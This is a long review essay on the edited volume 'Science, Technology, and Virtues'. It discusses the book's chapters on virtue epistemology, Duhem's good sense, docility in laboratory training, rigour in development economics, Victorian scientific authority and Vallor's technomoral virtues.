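# Science, Technology, and Virtues, edited by Emanuele Ratti and Thomas Stapleford

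## The book, its editors' case for virtue, and what "virtue" means

*Science, Technology, and Virtues: Contemporary Perspectives* is a collection of fourteen essays about what the idea of virtue can add to the study of scientists, engineers and the things they make. Oxford University Press published it in November 2021. A virtue is a stable excellence; in a person, it is a trait of character, built by practice, that leads the person to act and judge well, such as honesty or patience. Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that explains right action through such traits. Since the 1980s, philosophers have tried the same approach to knowledge, called virtue epistemology, which explains what makes a belief well founded by looking at qualities of the believer, such as care and fairness.

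Ratti and Stapleford (2021) divide the essays in *Science, Technology, and Virtues* into four parts. The three chapters on science cover Victorian Britain, science as a shared practice in the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's sense, and the use of social science to study scientists' virtues. The four on technology cover emerging technologies, mindfulness, engineers' technical decisions, and the prospect of practical wisdom in machines. Another four, including Ratti's, concern epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The last three are about research ethics and how to teach it.

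Emanuele Ratti is a philosopher of science and technology. He is now a senior lecturer at the University of Bristol and previously spent almost five years at the University of Notre Dame. Thomas Stapleford is a historian of economics and the human sciences at Notre Dame who wrote a political history of American cost-of-living statistics.

The book grew out of a workshop that Ratti and Stapleford held at Notre Dame on 5–7 April 2018. The programme, University of Notre Dame's *Science, Technology, and the Good Life* (2018), gives the aim as advancing virtue "as an analytic concept" in the history, philosophy and sociology of science. The university lists the workshop as part of a larger project, Developing Virtues in the Practice of Science, which began in 2016 with Stapleford as one of its three leaders and concentrated on biology laboratories. The Templeton Religion Trust paid for both. Every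 chapter outside the technology part has at least one author on the list of participants, but none of the four technology authors is on it, so the editors presumably found those essays elsewhere.

### Habit, rules and practical wisdom

Aristotle thought of a virtue as a mean between two ways of going wrong. On a website about virtue for scientists, the University of Notre Dame gives the example of courage, a disposition to face challenges appropriately. A coward has too little of it and a reckless person has too much. Scepticism about data is similar, since a scientist can accept results too readily or keep refusing them after they have been proven.

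People become courageous through habituation, not by learning a definition. They do brave things, at first under guidance and in imitation of others, until they respond that way readily. In *The Virtue of Justice and the Practice of Science*, Ratti describes virtues as entrenched habits or character traits that a person has cultivated, and mentions patience and perseverance as traits that connect a scientist with the object of inquiry. A virtue is more than a reflex, though, because the learner has to understand why the action is right as well as knowing that it is.

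This distinguishes virtue from rule-following. A technician can follow a safety rule exactly without caring about its purpose, and no rule can cover every case. *Docility as a Primary Virtue in Scientific Research* (Bezuidenhout, Ratti and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the second point with a classroom game from the sociologist Harry Collins. Students receive instructions for continuing a sequence of actions and must misunderstand them in as many ways as they can, each time producing a continuation that a reasonable person could defend. Collins concludes that "rules do not contain the rules for their own application".

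Somebody therefore has to apply them, and Aristotle called the ability to do this well phronesis, or practical wisdom. It means judging what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it. Medieval philosophers called it prudence. A person with phronesis knows when to follow a procedure and when to depart from it. The other virtues also depend on it. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness, but exactly where depends on the circumstances. The drawback is that an outsider can usually check whether somebody followed a rule, but has a much harder time checking whether somebody judged well.

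### The editors' case

In the abstract of their introduction, *Using Virtue to Think About Science and Technology*, Stapleford and Ratti (2021) call ancient ideas of virtue "a surprising source" for analyzing modern science. They open with a brief history meant to make it less surprising. An announcement for the project's closing conference, University of Notre Dame's *Practicing Science* (2018), outlines such a history. From ancient Greece through the Middle Ages, philosophers saw the study of nature as a way to develop intellectual and moral virtues. The conception of science changed dramatically in the early modern period, but the link survived well into the nineteenth century, when scholars held that research both required and cultivated certain virtues. In the twentieth century, people largely stopped using the language of virtue to talk about science.

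The editors claim that intellectual and moral character, which they describe as "embodied dispositions for action", remains central to the pursuit of a good life "even in an age of high technology and science". The publisher's description of the book gives a more practical argument, that scientific work requires judgement, mental habits and proper emotional responses as well as prescribed rules.

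In his 2016 blog post *Investigating the Connections Between the Practice of Science and Virtues*, Ratti quotes the historian Steven Shapin, who later gave the workshop's opening lecture. Shapin holds that scientific knowledge gains its authority partly through familiarity, trust and the recognition of personal virtues, and that this sounds perverse because most people take such knowledge to be impersonal. Ratti's slogan in the post, which he rightly offers as a working hypothesis, is that "virtues make better persons and a better science". Either claim could be true without the other, since a laboratory might produce excellent results without making its members better people. The history shows that scientists and philosophers long talked about research in terms of virtue, but they could have been wrong, so it doesn't settle either claim.

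Stapleford and Ratti did not impose a single theory of virtue on their contributors. They deny that the subject needs a unified approach, and they invite readers to take whatever helps with their own questions. Nyrup (2023), in *Review of Emanuele Ratti and Thomas A. Stapleford’s Science, Technology, and Virtues*, points out that the contributors ascribe virtues to different things: scientists and engineers, science as a practice, theories and devices, and the people who use the devices. Some contributors mean little more by "virtue" than "character trait" or "excellence", while others draw heavily on Aristotle or MacIntyre. Nyrup concludes that the motivating questions "don't quite come together as a single conversation". Janine Gondolf, who reviewed the book in 2022, also found no common starting point or shared aim. She recommended the book but would have liked an epilogue to collect its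 scattered parts.

Given the editors' aim, this is more a fair description than a charge of failure. They wanted to bring together research programmes that had arrived at virtue separately, and Nyrup grants that they succeeded. But because the chapters use "virtue" in different senses, they cannot simply support one another. Good evidence that honest researchers do better work, for example, would not support the claim that simple theories are more likely to be true, although "virtue" is the usual word in both discussions.

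### Excellence and character

Ratti's own chapter, "Epistemology, Philosophy of Science, and Virtue", addresses part of this ambiguity. According to reviews, it surveys "virtue-talk" about science and the main theories behind it, focusing particularly on links between virtue epistemology and the physicist Pierre Duhem. Ratti distinguishes virtue as excellence from virtue as character. Anything with a function or standard can have an excellence, such as a knife's sharpness, but only a person can have a character, with the motives and training that go into it.

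Dana Tulodziecki's chapter, "Virtues in Scientific Practice", is about the qualities that make a theory good. *Epistemic Objectivity and the Virtues* lists the usual ones: fit with the available data, predictive accuracy, explanatory power, simplicity, coherence, internal consistency, and sometimes beauty or practical usefulness. Philosophers turn to these qualities when they face underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence does not decide between theories. Tulodziecki explains the reasoning in *Epistemic virtues and the success of science*. The standard argument from underdetermination assumes that only empirical evidence can give us a reason to believe one theory over another. Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that simplicity and the other virtues are also reasons, because a theory that has them is more likely to be true. Realists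 must then explain why, for example, a simple theory is more likely to be true and not just easier to work with.

According to reviewers, Tulodziecki wants an account of these virtues that researchers can assess empirically, and she resists treating them as mere conveniences in her chapter. She has since developed her own position, the "Epistemic Labour View". In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki (2025) uses it to work out what the virtues of theories can and cannot resolve in actual scientific cases.

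A scientist doesn't have to be virtuous to produce a theory with these virtues, since even a spiteful person can devise a simple theory. But the two senses of "virtue" are hard to separate when the virtues of theories conflict. If one theory is simpler and its rival explains more, scientists have to decide how much each quality counts. Duhem thought that no formula could make this decision, which leaves it to the scientist's judgement, and perhaps character.

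### Duhem's good sense

Duhem's problem arises when an experiment does not produce the predicted result. A physicist cannot derive a prediction from a hypothesis H alone. She also needs auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about her instruments, her samples and other relevant laws. If H and all the auxiliaries are true, a certain observation O must follow. If O does not occur, she can deduce that at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but not which one.

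She can keep the hypothesis under test and change an auxiliary assumption, or keep the auxiliary assumptions and drop the hypothesis. Fairweather, in *The epistemic value of good sense*, follows Duhem in calling the first choice timidity and the second boldness. Either change may make the theory fit the experiment again. If both do, she has two theories that fit the evidence, and logic cannot rank one above the other. Bhakthavatsalam (2017), in *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism*, notes that Duhem worried mainly about which hypothesis to discard, whereas recent philosophers usually discuss how to choose between complete rival theories.

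Duhem observed that physicists do eventually settle their controversies. He credited this to "good sense" (*bon sens*), a judgement partly intuitive and partly cultivated. His example was Louis Pasteur, who expected rabbits injected with a certain substance to die. If one injected rabbit lives, or one untreated rabbit dies, Pasteur need not give up the idea at once, because something may have gone wrong with the experiment. But at some point a run of such results should count against it. Duhem compared the decision to a court's, with some evidence favouring conviction and some acquittal. He also thought that judging well required moral qualities, among them "rectitude, probity, detachment from all interest and all passions".

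David Stump argued in 2007 that Duhem's good sense is a virtue, and that Duhem was a virtue epistemologist before the term existed. Stump compared him with Linda Zagzebski, who holds that justified belief comes from a cluster of intellectual virtues in much the way that right action comes from moral ones. Her list of virtues resembles Duhem's, and both deny that a complete set of rules could replace judgement. On Stump's reading, the evidence cannot single out a theory, so a theory is the right one to choose because an impartial and honest scientist would choose it.

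Milena Ivanova objected in 2010 that this gives good sense too much credit. In her reading, Duhem brought it in to explain, after the fact, how physicists come to choose theories that succeed. Belief in a theory is justified later, when the theory correctly predicts something new. She also asked which of two scientists has good sense when both claim it but choose different theories. In a later paper, *Is There a Place for Epistemic Virtues in Theory Choice?*, she argues that neither the virtues of theories nor the virtues of scientists will pick out a single theory.

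Fairweather tries to keep something from both. Good sense provides uniqueness by selecting one theory from the candidates. A successful new prediction then gives that theory its evidential support. Prediction alone could not single out one theory, since a rival might make the same prediction.

Bhakthavatsalam thinks no such compromise is necessary. She thinks Ivanova confuses Duhem's thesis that physicists use good sense, which explains their choices, with good sense itself, which according to the thesis justifies them. Her reading draws on agent reliabilism, John Greco's view that a belief is in good standing when it comes from a stable and reliable disposition in the believer's cognitive character. The stability requirement rules out flukes. In a well-known example, a brain lesion causes its victim to believe, correctly but against all the evidence, that she has a brain lesion. The process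 is reliable, but nobody would say that she knows she has one. A physicist's trained judgement meets the requirement because it is part of how she thinks in general.

This is a neat account of why good sense might deserve trust, but it doesn't help decide between Ivanova's two scientists. We judge reliability by track record, and both scientists may have a good one when they make their choice. The account also makes the virtue less demanding, since Greco requires only that believers think as people ordinarily do when trying to get things right, which is much less than Duhem's rectitude and probity.

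### Can a bad person be a good scientist?

Ratti had taken up the dispute in a 2017 blog post. By then it had moved from how to interpret Duhem to whether good scientists need virtues at all. Ivanova and Cédric Paternotte argued that they don't, and their example was again Pasteur. In the 1860s Pasteur publicly dismissed the experiments in favour of spontaneous generation, the theory that life can arise without a parent organism. His notebooks show that he had gathered evidence for it and did not disclose it. He was also convinced of his own germ theory before the evidence was decisive, and he turned out to be right. Ivanova and Paternotte conclude that vices can help science.

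Ratti, in *Unity of Virtues and the Practice of Science*, replies that they have assumed a strong form of the old doctrine of the unity of the virtues, which says that nobody can have one virtue without having them all. If that were true, one dishonest episode would make Pasteur entirely vicious. But even Thomas Aquinas allowed for "imperfect" virtues that exist alongside vices. Ratti's example is James Watson and Francis Crick, who, by the usual account, used Rosalind Franklin's DNA data without her permission. Yet they also took seriously a letter from the physicist George Gamow, an outsider to biology, who proposed treating the relation between DNA and amino acids as a coding problem. Gamow's solution failed, but his framing of the problem guided the work that cracked the genetic code. Ratti says Watson and Crick were open-minded in this case, or at least behaved as if they were.

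That answers the claim that a vice in one place excludes virtue everywhere else. It does not quite answer the Pasteur case, where the objection is that the vice itself produced the useful results. Bezuidenhout and colleagues take a different defence from the philosopher Jason Baehr, which drops the claim that knowledge requires virtue. On Baehr's view, intellectual virtues make someone admirable as a thinker and more reliable with evidence, so a successful scoundrel is no counterexample. Paternotte may not be far from this view. In *Scientific virtues and vices*, Paternotte still denies that virtues are necessary or sufficient for choosing the right theory, but thinks they can speed up a community's convergence on a good one, which would be reason enough for a working scientist to want them.

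### Docility

Paternotte mentions a community, but most of this debate considers one scientist facing the evidence alone. Shaw (2020), in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, challenges the individual reading of Duhem and moves good sense towards social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. In a 2018 article in *Minerva*, Louise Bezuidenhout, Ratti, Nathaniel Warne and Dori Beeler similarly argue that philosophers' accounts of scientific virtue leave out the fact that scientists work in groups and learn most of their craft from other people. They identify docility as the virtue that makes somebody good at learning to be a scientist.

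The medieval term *docilitas* meant readiness to be taught, whereas "docile" in everyday English means submissive. Philosophers in the medieval tradition counted *docilitas* as a part of prudence. Bezuidenhout and colleagues use "docility" to mean openness to what others can teach, combined with a critical attitude to what they say. It applies to teachers too, who should be able to learn from their students.

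A submissive student following a laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, adds solution A to solution B because that is the written instruction. A docile student follows the protocol just as carefully but also wants to understand the chemistry of that step and how it serves the purpose of the whole experiment. The difference may not show while everything works, but it matters when the experiment fails or the student has to adapt the protocol to other equipment.

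The four authors think that universities teach this attitude in lectures and seminars but discourage it in practical classes. In lectures and seminars, science students meet conflicting data and rival interpretations, and their teachers tell them to take nothing at face value. In undergraduate practical classes, staff have tested every protocol in advance, and the students who follow the instructions do best. Many students then enter research laboratories, where protocols need constant adjustment, with little practice in questioning them. Bezuidenhout and colleagues connect this training with the reproducibility crisis, the finding in several sciences that other researchers often cannot repeat published results.

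The description of the two kinds of teaching is convincing. The link to reproducibility is more speculative, because the authors support it with an example rather than a comparison of differently trained researchers. *Docility is not Passiveness* (Beeler and Bezuidenhout, 2018) adds case studies based on observation inside laboratories, which help to show what docility looks like in practice but cannot measure its effect on results. The remedy, practical classes in which students work out and defend their own protocols, would take time and money, and science departments that need to save often cut the teaching laboratory first.

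## Virtue in scientific research: five case studies

### Goods of excellence

A student who joins a laboratory learns its techniques and picks up what the people there think the work is for. In their chapter, "Seeing Science as a Communal Practice", Stapleford and the philosopher Daniel Hicks treat that purpose as the key to a scientist's virtues. They start from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which did much to revive virtue ethics. Robert Pennock and Jon Miller also use MacIntyre in their chapter on scientists, as does Jon Alan Schmidt in his chapter on engineers.

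Hicks and Stapleford had already set out their theory in an article for historians, *The Virtues of Scientific Practice* (2016), which defines a communal practice as a "complex, collaborative, socially organized, goal-oriented, sustained activity". Driving to work does not qualify because commuters, though they follow rules, aren't trying to achieve anything together. Chess players, by contrast, compete with one another but also advance the art of chess, which they value for its own sake. Members of a practice can disagree about a lot, as long as they answer to one another. Cosmologists, for example, have to take criticism from quantum theorists seriously, but not criticism from astrologers.

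The art of chess is what MacIntyre calls a good of excellence. Money, power and status are goods of efficiency, which people want as means to something else and can get in many ways besides chess. Hicks and Stapleford find four marks of a good of excellence in MacIntyre's writings. It is collective, since one person's having it does not stop others from having it. Practitioners value it in itself, and it fits into their wider view of a good life. It is also progressive, because they get better at achieving it and at understanding what it is. A chemist who synthesizes a new compound and publishes the method gives other chemists something to build on. If she keeps the method secret to make money, she is treating the synthesis as a good of efficiency.

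Philosophers disagree about whether anything has value "in itself", so Hicks and Stapleford offer a social test. Something has intrinsic value for the members of a practice if they cannot dismiss it just because it has no other use. For example, a cosmologist cannot reject a colleague's work on the early universe on the grounds that it will never lead to a product.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu would have rejected this distinction. He analysed every practice, however disinterested it looked, as a competition for capital, whether material goods or prestige. Hicks and Stapleford agree that scientists have always wanted money and reputation, and that research needs both. But a person who wants nothing else will ask "What can I get away with?", and a practice needs honest and courageous members to protect it from such people. They suggest that this protection has failed in commercial drug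 research, where the pursuit of profit now undermines both excellent work and health.

The goals of a practice also determine which traits count as virtues in it. In 1894 the physicist Arthur Worthington photographed the splash of a drop of mercury and was stunned by how irregular it was. He had published symmetrical drawings of such splashes. When he went back to his notebooks, he found that his original sketches had been irregular too, and that he had tidied them for publication. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the story to illustrate a change in the aim of scientific pictures, from showing an ideal form to recording what is there. The new aim made self-restraint a virtue. Hicks and Stapleford conclude that virtues are always relative to a practice, so a virtue in one may be a vice in another. MacIntyre would not go so far, because he thinks a good person has to resolve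 such conflicts.

If virtues are relative in this way, an excellent researcher could easily be a bad person. Hicks and Stapleford consider an astronomer who does meticulous work on distant planets and sexually harasses graduate students. They reply that he drives promising people out of the field and tempts his colleagues to cover for him, so he damages the practice and cannot be an excellent member of it. This is right if membership includes teaching and dealing fairly with colleagues, as it surely should. But his discoveries still stand, so their reply doesn't show that his vices made his results worse.

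### Rigour in development economics

Stapleford and Hicks apply the theory to rigour, a virtue few researchers would reject, in development economics, the study of how poor countries and households become less poor. Many economists in the field rely on randomized controlled trials. A researcher might take forty villages, pick twenty at random to receive free bed nets, and later compare the rates of malaria. Because the villages were chosen at random, a large difference is probably due to the nets. Economists say such a result has internal validity, meaning that it is reliable for the villages in the study. It has external validity if it also holds elsewhere, which it may not if people in the next country already own nets.

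A little algebra shows why the two can come apart. Let τ_A be a programme's true effect in the place where the trial happened, and τ_B its true effect in the place where a government wants to use it. A government that relies on the trial makes an error of

(estimate − τ_A) + (τ_A − τ_B).

Randomization removes bias from the first term but does not affect the second. Suppose a scholarship raises school attendance by ten percentage points in country A but by only two in country B. A perfect trial in A gives an estimate of ten points. A crude survey in B that overstates the effect by three points gives five, which is much closer to the true effect in B.

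The economist Lant Pritchett's main complaint about randomized trials in development concerns their external validity. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, Pritchett (2021) observes that enthusiasm for these trials rests partly on an assumption that rigorous evidence leads to better policies. He argues that whether it does depends critically on how far the results carry over to other settings. Defenders of experiments are tired of this complaint, and a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog lists it among the double standards that critics apply to experimental work. A survey of a single country does raise the same question.

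Stapleford and Hicks, according to Nyrup, interpret the dispute over rigour as an ethical disagreement about whether the field should mainly provide knowledge for understanding or knowledge for action. An economist who wants understanding will care most about establishing that one thing caused another, even if only in forty villages. For an economist who wants to guide action, a flawless result about the wrong place has little value. Both would call themselves rigorous, but they mean different virtues by the word because they disagree about the good that rigour serves. Better statistics will not settle that disagreement, since it concerns what is worth doing.

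This diagnosis is helpful but doesn't cover the whole dispute. Pritchett judges trials by their usefulness for policy, and many of their supporters also claim that trials are useful in this way. For people who agree on that aim, the remaining question is the factual one of whether effects differ from place to place by more than the typical bias of a local study. The two aims also don't always conflict. In *When Virtues Are Vices*, Hicks distinguishes epistemic values, which promote truth, from pragmatic values, which promote practical goods such as health, and allows that a feature of research can be both. When economists do disagree about aims, the theory can't be used to settle who is right because, as Hicks and Stapleford admit, it separates goods of excellence from goods of efficiency but doesn't help to choose between rival goods of excellence.

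### What the rules leave out

In *Virtue and Contingent History*, the philosopher of physics Laura Ruetsche more or less takes for granted that science should give us well-supported beliefs about the world. She asks whether following the right rules of inference is enough to achieve this. She calls the view that a theory of scientific knowledge needs to describe only such rules Traditionalism. Her main example comes from her teacher John Earman, who wanted to derive every valid rule of scientific inference from the mathematics of probability.

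Earman's approach is Bayesian. It treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief, which shows in the bets she would accept. Her degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability, or a bookmaker can exploit her. If she is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't, she will pay 60p for each of two tickets, one worth £1 if it rains and the other worth £1 if it stays dry. She has spent £1.20 and is certain to get back £1. When she learns some evidence E, she must also revise her belief in a hypothesis H by the rule of conditionalization:

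new P(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The rules barely constrain where she starts, so her first opinions can be pure prejudice. Bayesians reply that the evidence will eventually overcome it. Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. Five independent experiments then each produce a result four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each result multiplies the odds by four, so all five multiply them by 1,024. The first scientist's odds go from 9 to 1 in favour to 9,216 to 1, and the second's go from 9 to 1 against to about 114 to 1 in favour, which is more than 99% confidence. The results would leave a scientist's confidence unchanged only if it started at exactly 0% or 100%.

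Ruetsche doesn't object to these rules, but she thinks scientists also need something else, which she models on the philosopher John McDowell's reading of virtue in Aristotle. On this reading, virtue is a second nature: a capacity, acquired through training and a particular history, to notice and respond to reasons. It works more like eyesight than calculation. People without the right upbringing may fail to see that a remark was cruel, and no rulebook would make up for it. The remark is cruel whatever their upbringing taught them, even if they need training to see it.

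Her scientific example, taken from the philosopher Ian Hacking, is the astronomer Caroline Herschel. Other observers had to follow a suspected comet across the sky before they could identify it. By Hacking's account, Herschel could recognize one at once, and perhaps only her brother William could do the same. She had acquired the skill through long practice, and what she saw really was a comet.

A Traditionalist can admire Herschel and still be unimpressed by the argument. Ruetsche herself states the objection that Herschel is "a tank of evidence fueling a confirmation engine". On this view, the theory of knowledge studies how evidence confirms hypotheses and leaves the question of where the evidence comes from to other fields.

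### Stone tools and baboons

Ruetsche answers with two stories that she calls "quasi-historical". The first, based on Alison Wylie's discussion of Gero's 1983 work, takes place in archaeology in the 1970s. The leading researchers thought of early humans as hunters of mammoth and bison. They excavated kill sites and theorized about the tools, language and social life that such hunting required. They were puzzled about how people who depended on big game survived when it went extinct. Meanwhile, specialists in a low-status branch of the field, many of them women, were examining the wear on the edges of stone tools under microscopes to work out what people had used them for. They found that many of the supposed hunting tools had been used for foraging. People had not been living on mammoth and bison alone, so their survival was no puzzle. But the theorists were slow to take notice of these findings.

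Ruetsche argues that those theorists' community handled evidence badly because its members gave less credence to people with less status, even though each theorist may have updated perfectly on the evidence they had.

A Bayesian could add a rule that scientists must use all the available evidence, and by that rule the theorists were at fault. But nobody can read everything, and deciding whose work to read takes judgement that the rule does not supply. Even so, the specialists in tool wear lacked an audience rather than any skill, so the case shows more about status than about second nature.

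The second story fits the argument better. After the Second World War, primatologists studied how male dominance organized groups of monkeys and apes, and spent most of their field time watching aggressive males. A later generation, many of them women and many influenced by the women's movement, thought of hypotheses in which females and infants mattered, and watched a wider range of behaviour. Their hypotheses proved better by the ordinary standards of evidence. Ruetsche quotes the historian Donna Haraway on DeVore and Jay, two students of the same teacher. DeVore saw a baboon troop with males at the centre. Jay, watching langurs, saw that the infant was a focus of attention, but this hardly figured in her main conclusions because it did not fit the accepted account.

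Scientists can apply rules of inference only to hypotheses that somebody has thought of and evidence that somebody has collected. The two scientists in the betting example converge only because somebody has already framed the hypothesis and run five experiments. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Ruetsche quotes, says that washing out prejudice takes a very long run and many more rival hypotheses than scientists actually consider. So the abilities that supply hypotheses and evidence contribute as much to the justification of a theory as the rules do, and Ruetsche thinks they equally deserve to be called epistemic. A Traditionalist could insist on keeping that word for inference alone, but the disagreement would then be about a label, and anyone who wants to improve science would still have to attend to both the abilities and the rules.

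Ruetsche then asks how to organize a scientific community so that it makes good use of its members' second natures. It should include people with relevantly different histories and take what they notice seriously. She follows the philosopher Helen Longino, who calls a community objective to the extent that it permits criticism of assumptions nearly all its members share. Such criticism requires humility about other people's testimony, patience with unfamiliar methods, and enough trust to spend time on evidence others collected. These are ordinary moral virtues, so it would seem that good scientists would also be good people.

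Railton describes a less attractive possibility. Science today is commercial and fiercely competitive, and overcommitted principal investigators run many of its research groups, but he suggests that this might be a good system for finding the truth. Successful predictions attract money, and rival groups have good reason to produce results that challenge one another's favourite ideas. In such a system arrogance and overconfidence would be useful, and, as Ruetsche puts it, "Moral vices emerge as epistemic virtues!" She hopes that justice, objectivity and good lives support one another, but says she doesn't know whether they do. She adds that even if we learned which social arrangements produce the most knowledge, they might be unfair ones that we should refuse.

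The first two cases therefore differ on the effects of competition. For Hicks and Stapleford, researchers who care mainly about winning are a constant danger, because they will cheat if they can. The competitive science Railton describes works only if rivals catch those who cheat. Whether the temptation to cheat or the scrutiny of rivals has the stronger effect probably varies between fields, depending on how easily one laboratory can check another's results.

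### Virtue as a source of authority

Richard Bellon's chapter, "Sacrifice in Service to Truth", is about how Victorian scientists sought trust on the strength of their character, not only through predictions, which would earn it in Railton's account. According to Nyrup, Bellon argues that British scientists disagreed about religious, scientific and metaphysical truth but could unite around patience, humility, diligence and self-control. They believed that these traits helped them find the truth. Other people admired the same traits as moral ones, so a reputation for having them gave scientists both moral and intellectual authority.

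The Faraday Institute's account of Bellon's research describes how this worked in a religious society. Bellon studied scientists with different views of how God acted in creation, at a time when the vast timescales of the new geology troubled the many people who read the Bible literally. Victorians greatly valued self-discipline and self-sacrifice, and expected even self-interested people to work hard for distant goals. A geologist who spent years patiently collecting fossils showed a character his critics respected, whatever they thought of his conclusions.

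The Victorians agreed less about the virtues than their shared list suggests. Kidd, in *Confidence, Humility, and Hubris in Victorian Scientific Naturalism*, argues that what counts as humility depends on how much one thinks human beings can know, and therefore on one's whole picture of reality. Two Victorians could both praise humility but draw the line between confidence and hubris in different places. Victorian scientists also disagreed about how much restraint their work needed. The historian Saarloos recounts a clash between the physicists Peter Guthrie Tait and John Tyndall, who had defended the use of imagination in science. Tait regarded Tyndall's lack of restraint as a vice, while Tyndall thought Tait too cautious.

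Authority based on character can also exclude people. Hicks and Stapleford give the earlier example of seventeenth-century natural philosophers, whose ideal of gentlemanly honour marginalized women and anyone outside the landed gentry. The archaeologists Ruetsche describes did not talk of honour, but they made a similar mistake when they were slow to listen to specialists in a low-status field.

### Asking scientists

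Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, and Miller, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, asked living scientists which traits matter. Their Scientific Virtues Project concentrated on "exemplary" scientists, those whom their peers had honoured. AAAS's symposium summary, *Virtues of U.S. Scientists Guiding Scientific Practice* (2016), gives the sample at that stage as 500 exemplary scientists, drawn at random from members of the National Academies and winners of other major honours, plus a second group of junior scientists. The John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the study, describes a plan to interview 1,000 exemplary scientists. By 2021, when American Scientist published *Scientists Reflect about Ethics and Trust*, the project had reached 1,100 scientists and produced more than 500 hours of transcribed interviews, roughly half an hour per person.

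*The State of Scientific Virtues in the United States* (Miller, 2016) lists the main questions the researchers asked: which traits were important and how important, whether and how people could learn them, and whether they had changed over time. *Scientific Values and Character Virtues* (Pennock, 2016) reports a broad consensus. Curiosity, honesty and scepticism are prominent among the traits the scientists discussed. Many also brought up trust without being asked about it directly, and a search for the word returned more than a hundred pages of transcript. One scientist said that without trusting professors and collaborators "you would get absolutely nowhere", but wanted a balance between trust and scepticism.

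Pennock notes that the scientists did not claim always to live up to these ideals. They were describing traits that they valued in their most respected mentors and colleagues and tried to develop in themselves. A sample of honoured scientists can show what successful researchers admire, but not whether those traits made them successful, since unsuccessful researchers may admire honesty and curiosity just as much.

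The consensus may also depend on the questions asked. In *Objectivity, honesty, and integrity*, Hajek, Paul and ten Hagen (2024) looked instead at what American physicists, psychologists and historians wrote about virtue between 1945 and 2000. They found that talk of virtue persisted throughout the period, which qualifies the claim that it largely disappeared from twentieth-century science. But the importance of particular virtues, notably objectivity, varied between disciplines. Scientists asked about virtues in general terms might endorse much the same list and still weigh its items differently in their own work.

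### Failing well

Popular books about science often praise the researcher who fails, learns and tries again. Jutta Schickore, a historian and philosopher of science, interviewed scientists about success and failure for a chapter called "Is 'Failing Well' a Sign of Scientific Virtue?" Few of them thought of virtue in those terms, according to Nyrup. They widely saw failure and error as a stigma, and as the result of sloppy or even unethical work. A Columbia University workshop report that draws on Schickore notes that early-career scientists often treat errors as personal failures.

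Seen this way, a failed experiment is evidence against the person who did it, which leaves little room for failing well. Yet a careful scientist can be wrong. The Columbia report gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who received a Nobel Prize before others showed that he had not discovered two new elements, as he had thought. The flaw was clear only in hindsight, and the work still helped other physicists. It would be as odd to call Fermi sloppy as to praise him for failing. If there is a virtue here, it lies in how a scientist reports and uses a failure, and the word "failure" tends to obscure this.

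Schickore's interviews also suggest how scientists' sincere respect for honesty can conflict with their equally sincere disdain for failure. A junior researcher whose experiment has gone wrong has a reason to keep quiet about it, even in a laboratory where everybody values honesty. Researchers would have to compare notebooks with published papers, as historians did with Pasteur, or spend time in the laboratory to find out how often this happens.

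Knowing what scientists do doesn't tell us which of their habits produce knowledge. Ratti raised a version of this problem in his 2016 post, complaining that an earlier writer on science and virtue had not made clear whether his subject was how scientific training affects a life, which virtues make a good scientist, or whether good scientists are good people. Answering the second question requires comparing researchers or communities that differ in the relevant trait. Ruetsche's primatology case comes closest to such a comparison, because the field's theories improved after new observers with different interests arrived. But she chose and simplified a case in which the newcomers were right. A fair test would also count cases in which newcomers with equally distinctive second natures misled a field.

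## Virtue in engineering, in the use of technology and in machines

### Habits without a teacher

Scientists train for years under people who already do the work well. A new technology usually has no such teachers, because nobody has had time to become good at living with it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks this matters for character. In Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, she says new technologies "transform our habits", and Aristotle thought people form their characters through habit.

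Vallor's chapter deals with emerging technologies, and she makes her argument most fully in an earlier book, *Technology and the Virtues* (Vallor 2016). There she argues that robots, social media, surveillance and biomedical enhancement are changing human practices quickly and unpredictably. In her view, better technology will not be enough to cope with these changes, so people will also have to deliberately cultivate technomoral virtues, which are skills and strengths of character adapted to present conditions. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, a report of a talk by Vallor, adds that every technology presupposes some vision of a good life, and that its makers often assume everybody shares theirs. For example, a video service that starts the next episode automatically suits people who think an evening of television is time well spent.

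Vallor takes her account of self-cultivation from Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha. According to *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018), she finds seven features of it in all three traditions, and describes a dozen virtues that technology makes especially important and seven threats to them. When a critic suggested that the Buddhist material was ornamental, Vallor replied that it was essential. She wants an ethic for problems that affect the whole world, so she has good reason to draw on more than one culture. The agreement between the traditions supports her general method better than it supports any particular list of virtues, because Aristotle counted justified pride as a virtue and few Buddhists would.

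Nyrup mentions that Vallor's chapter also draws on the Confucian concept of "moral style". A passage in the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, suggests why the manner of an action might matter morally. Confucius complains that people think they honour their parents by feeding them, when they also feed their dogs and horses, and he asks what the difference is if they do it without reverence.

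Suppose a woman installs a camera in her elderly father's kitchen and gets an app notification every evening confirming that he has eaten. She used to phone him to find out. The camera may well make him safer, but it also removes her reason for calling. The University of Notre Dame quotes a definition of technomoral care as a disposition "to personally meet the needs" of the people around us, and the app makes it easy to stop meeting them personally. A rule against cameras would not help, and she could obey a rule to phone every day while reading her email. She has to notice what the calls were for and keep making them.

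This is a lot to expect of users, who have little control over how companies design their products. But Vallor's virtues are partly public, since technomoral courage includes speaking up against unethical practices in the development and use of technology.

### Attention and values

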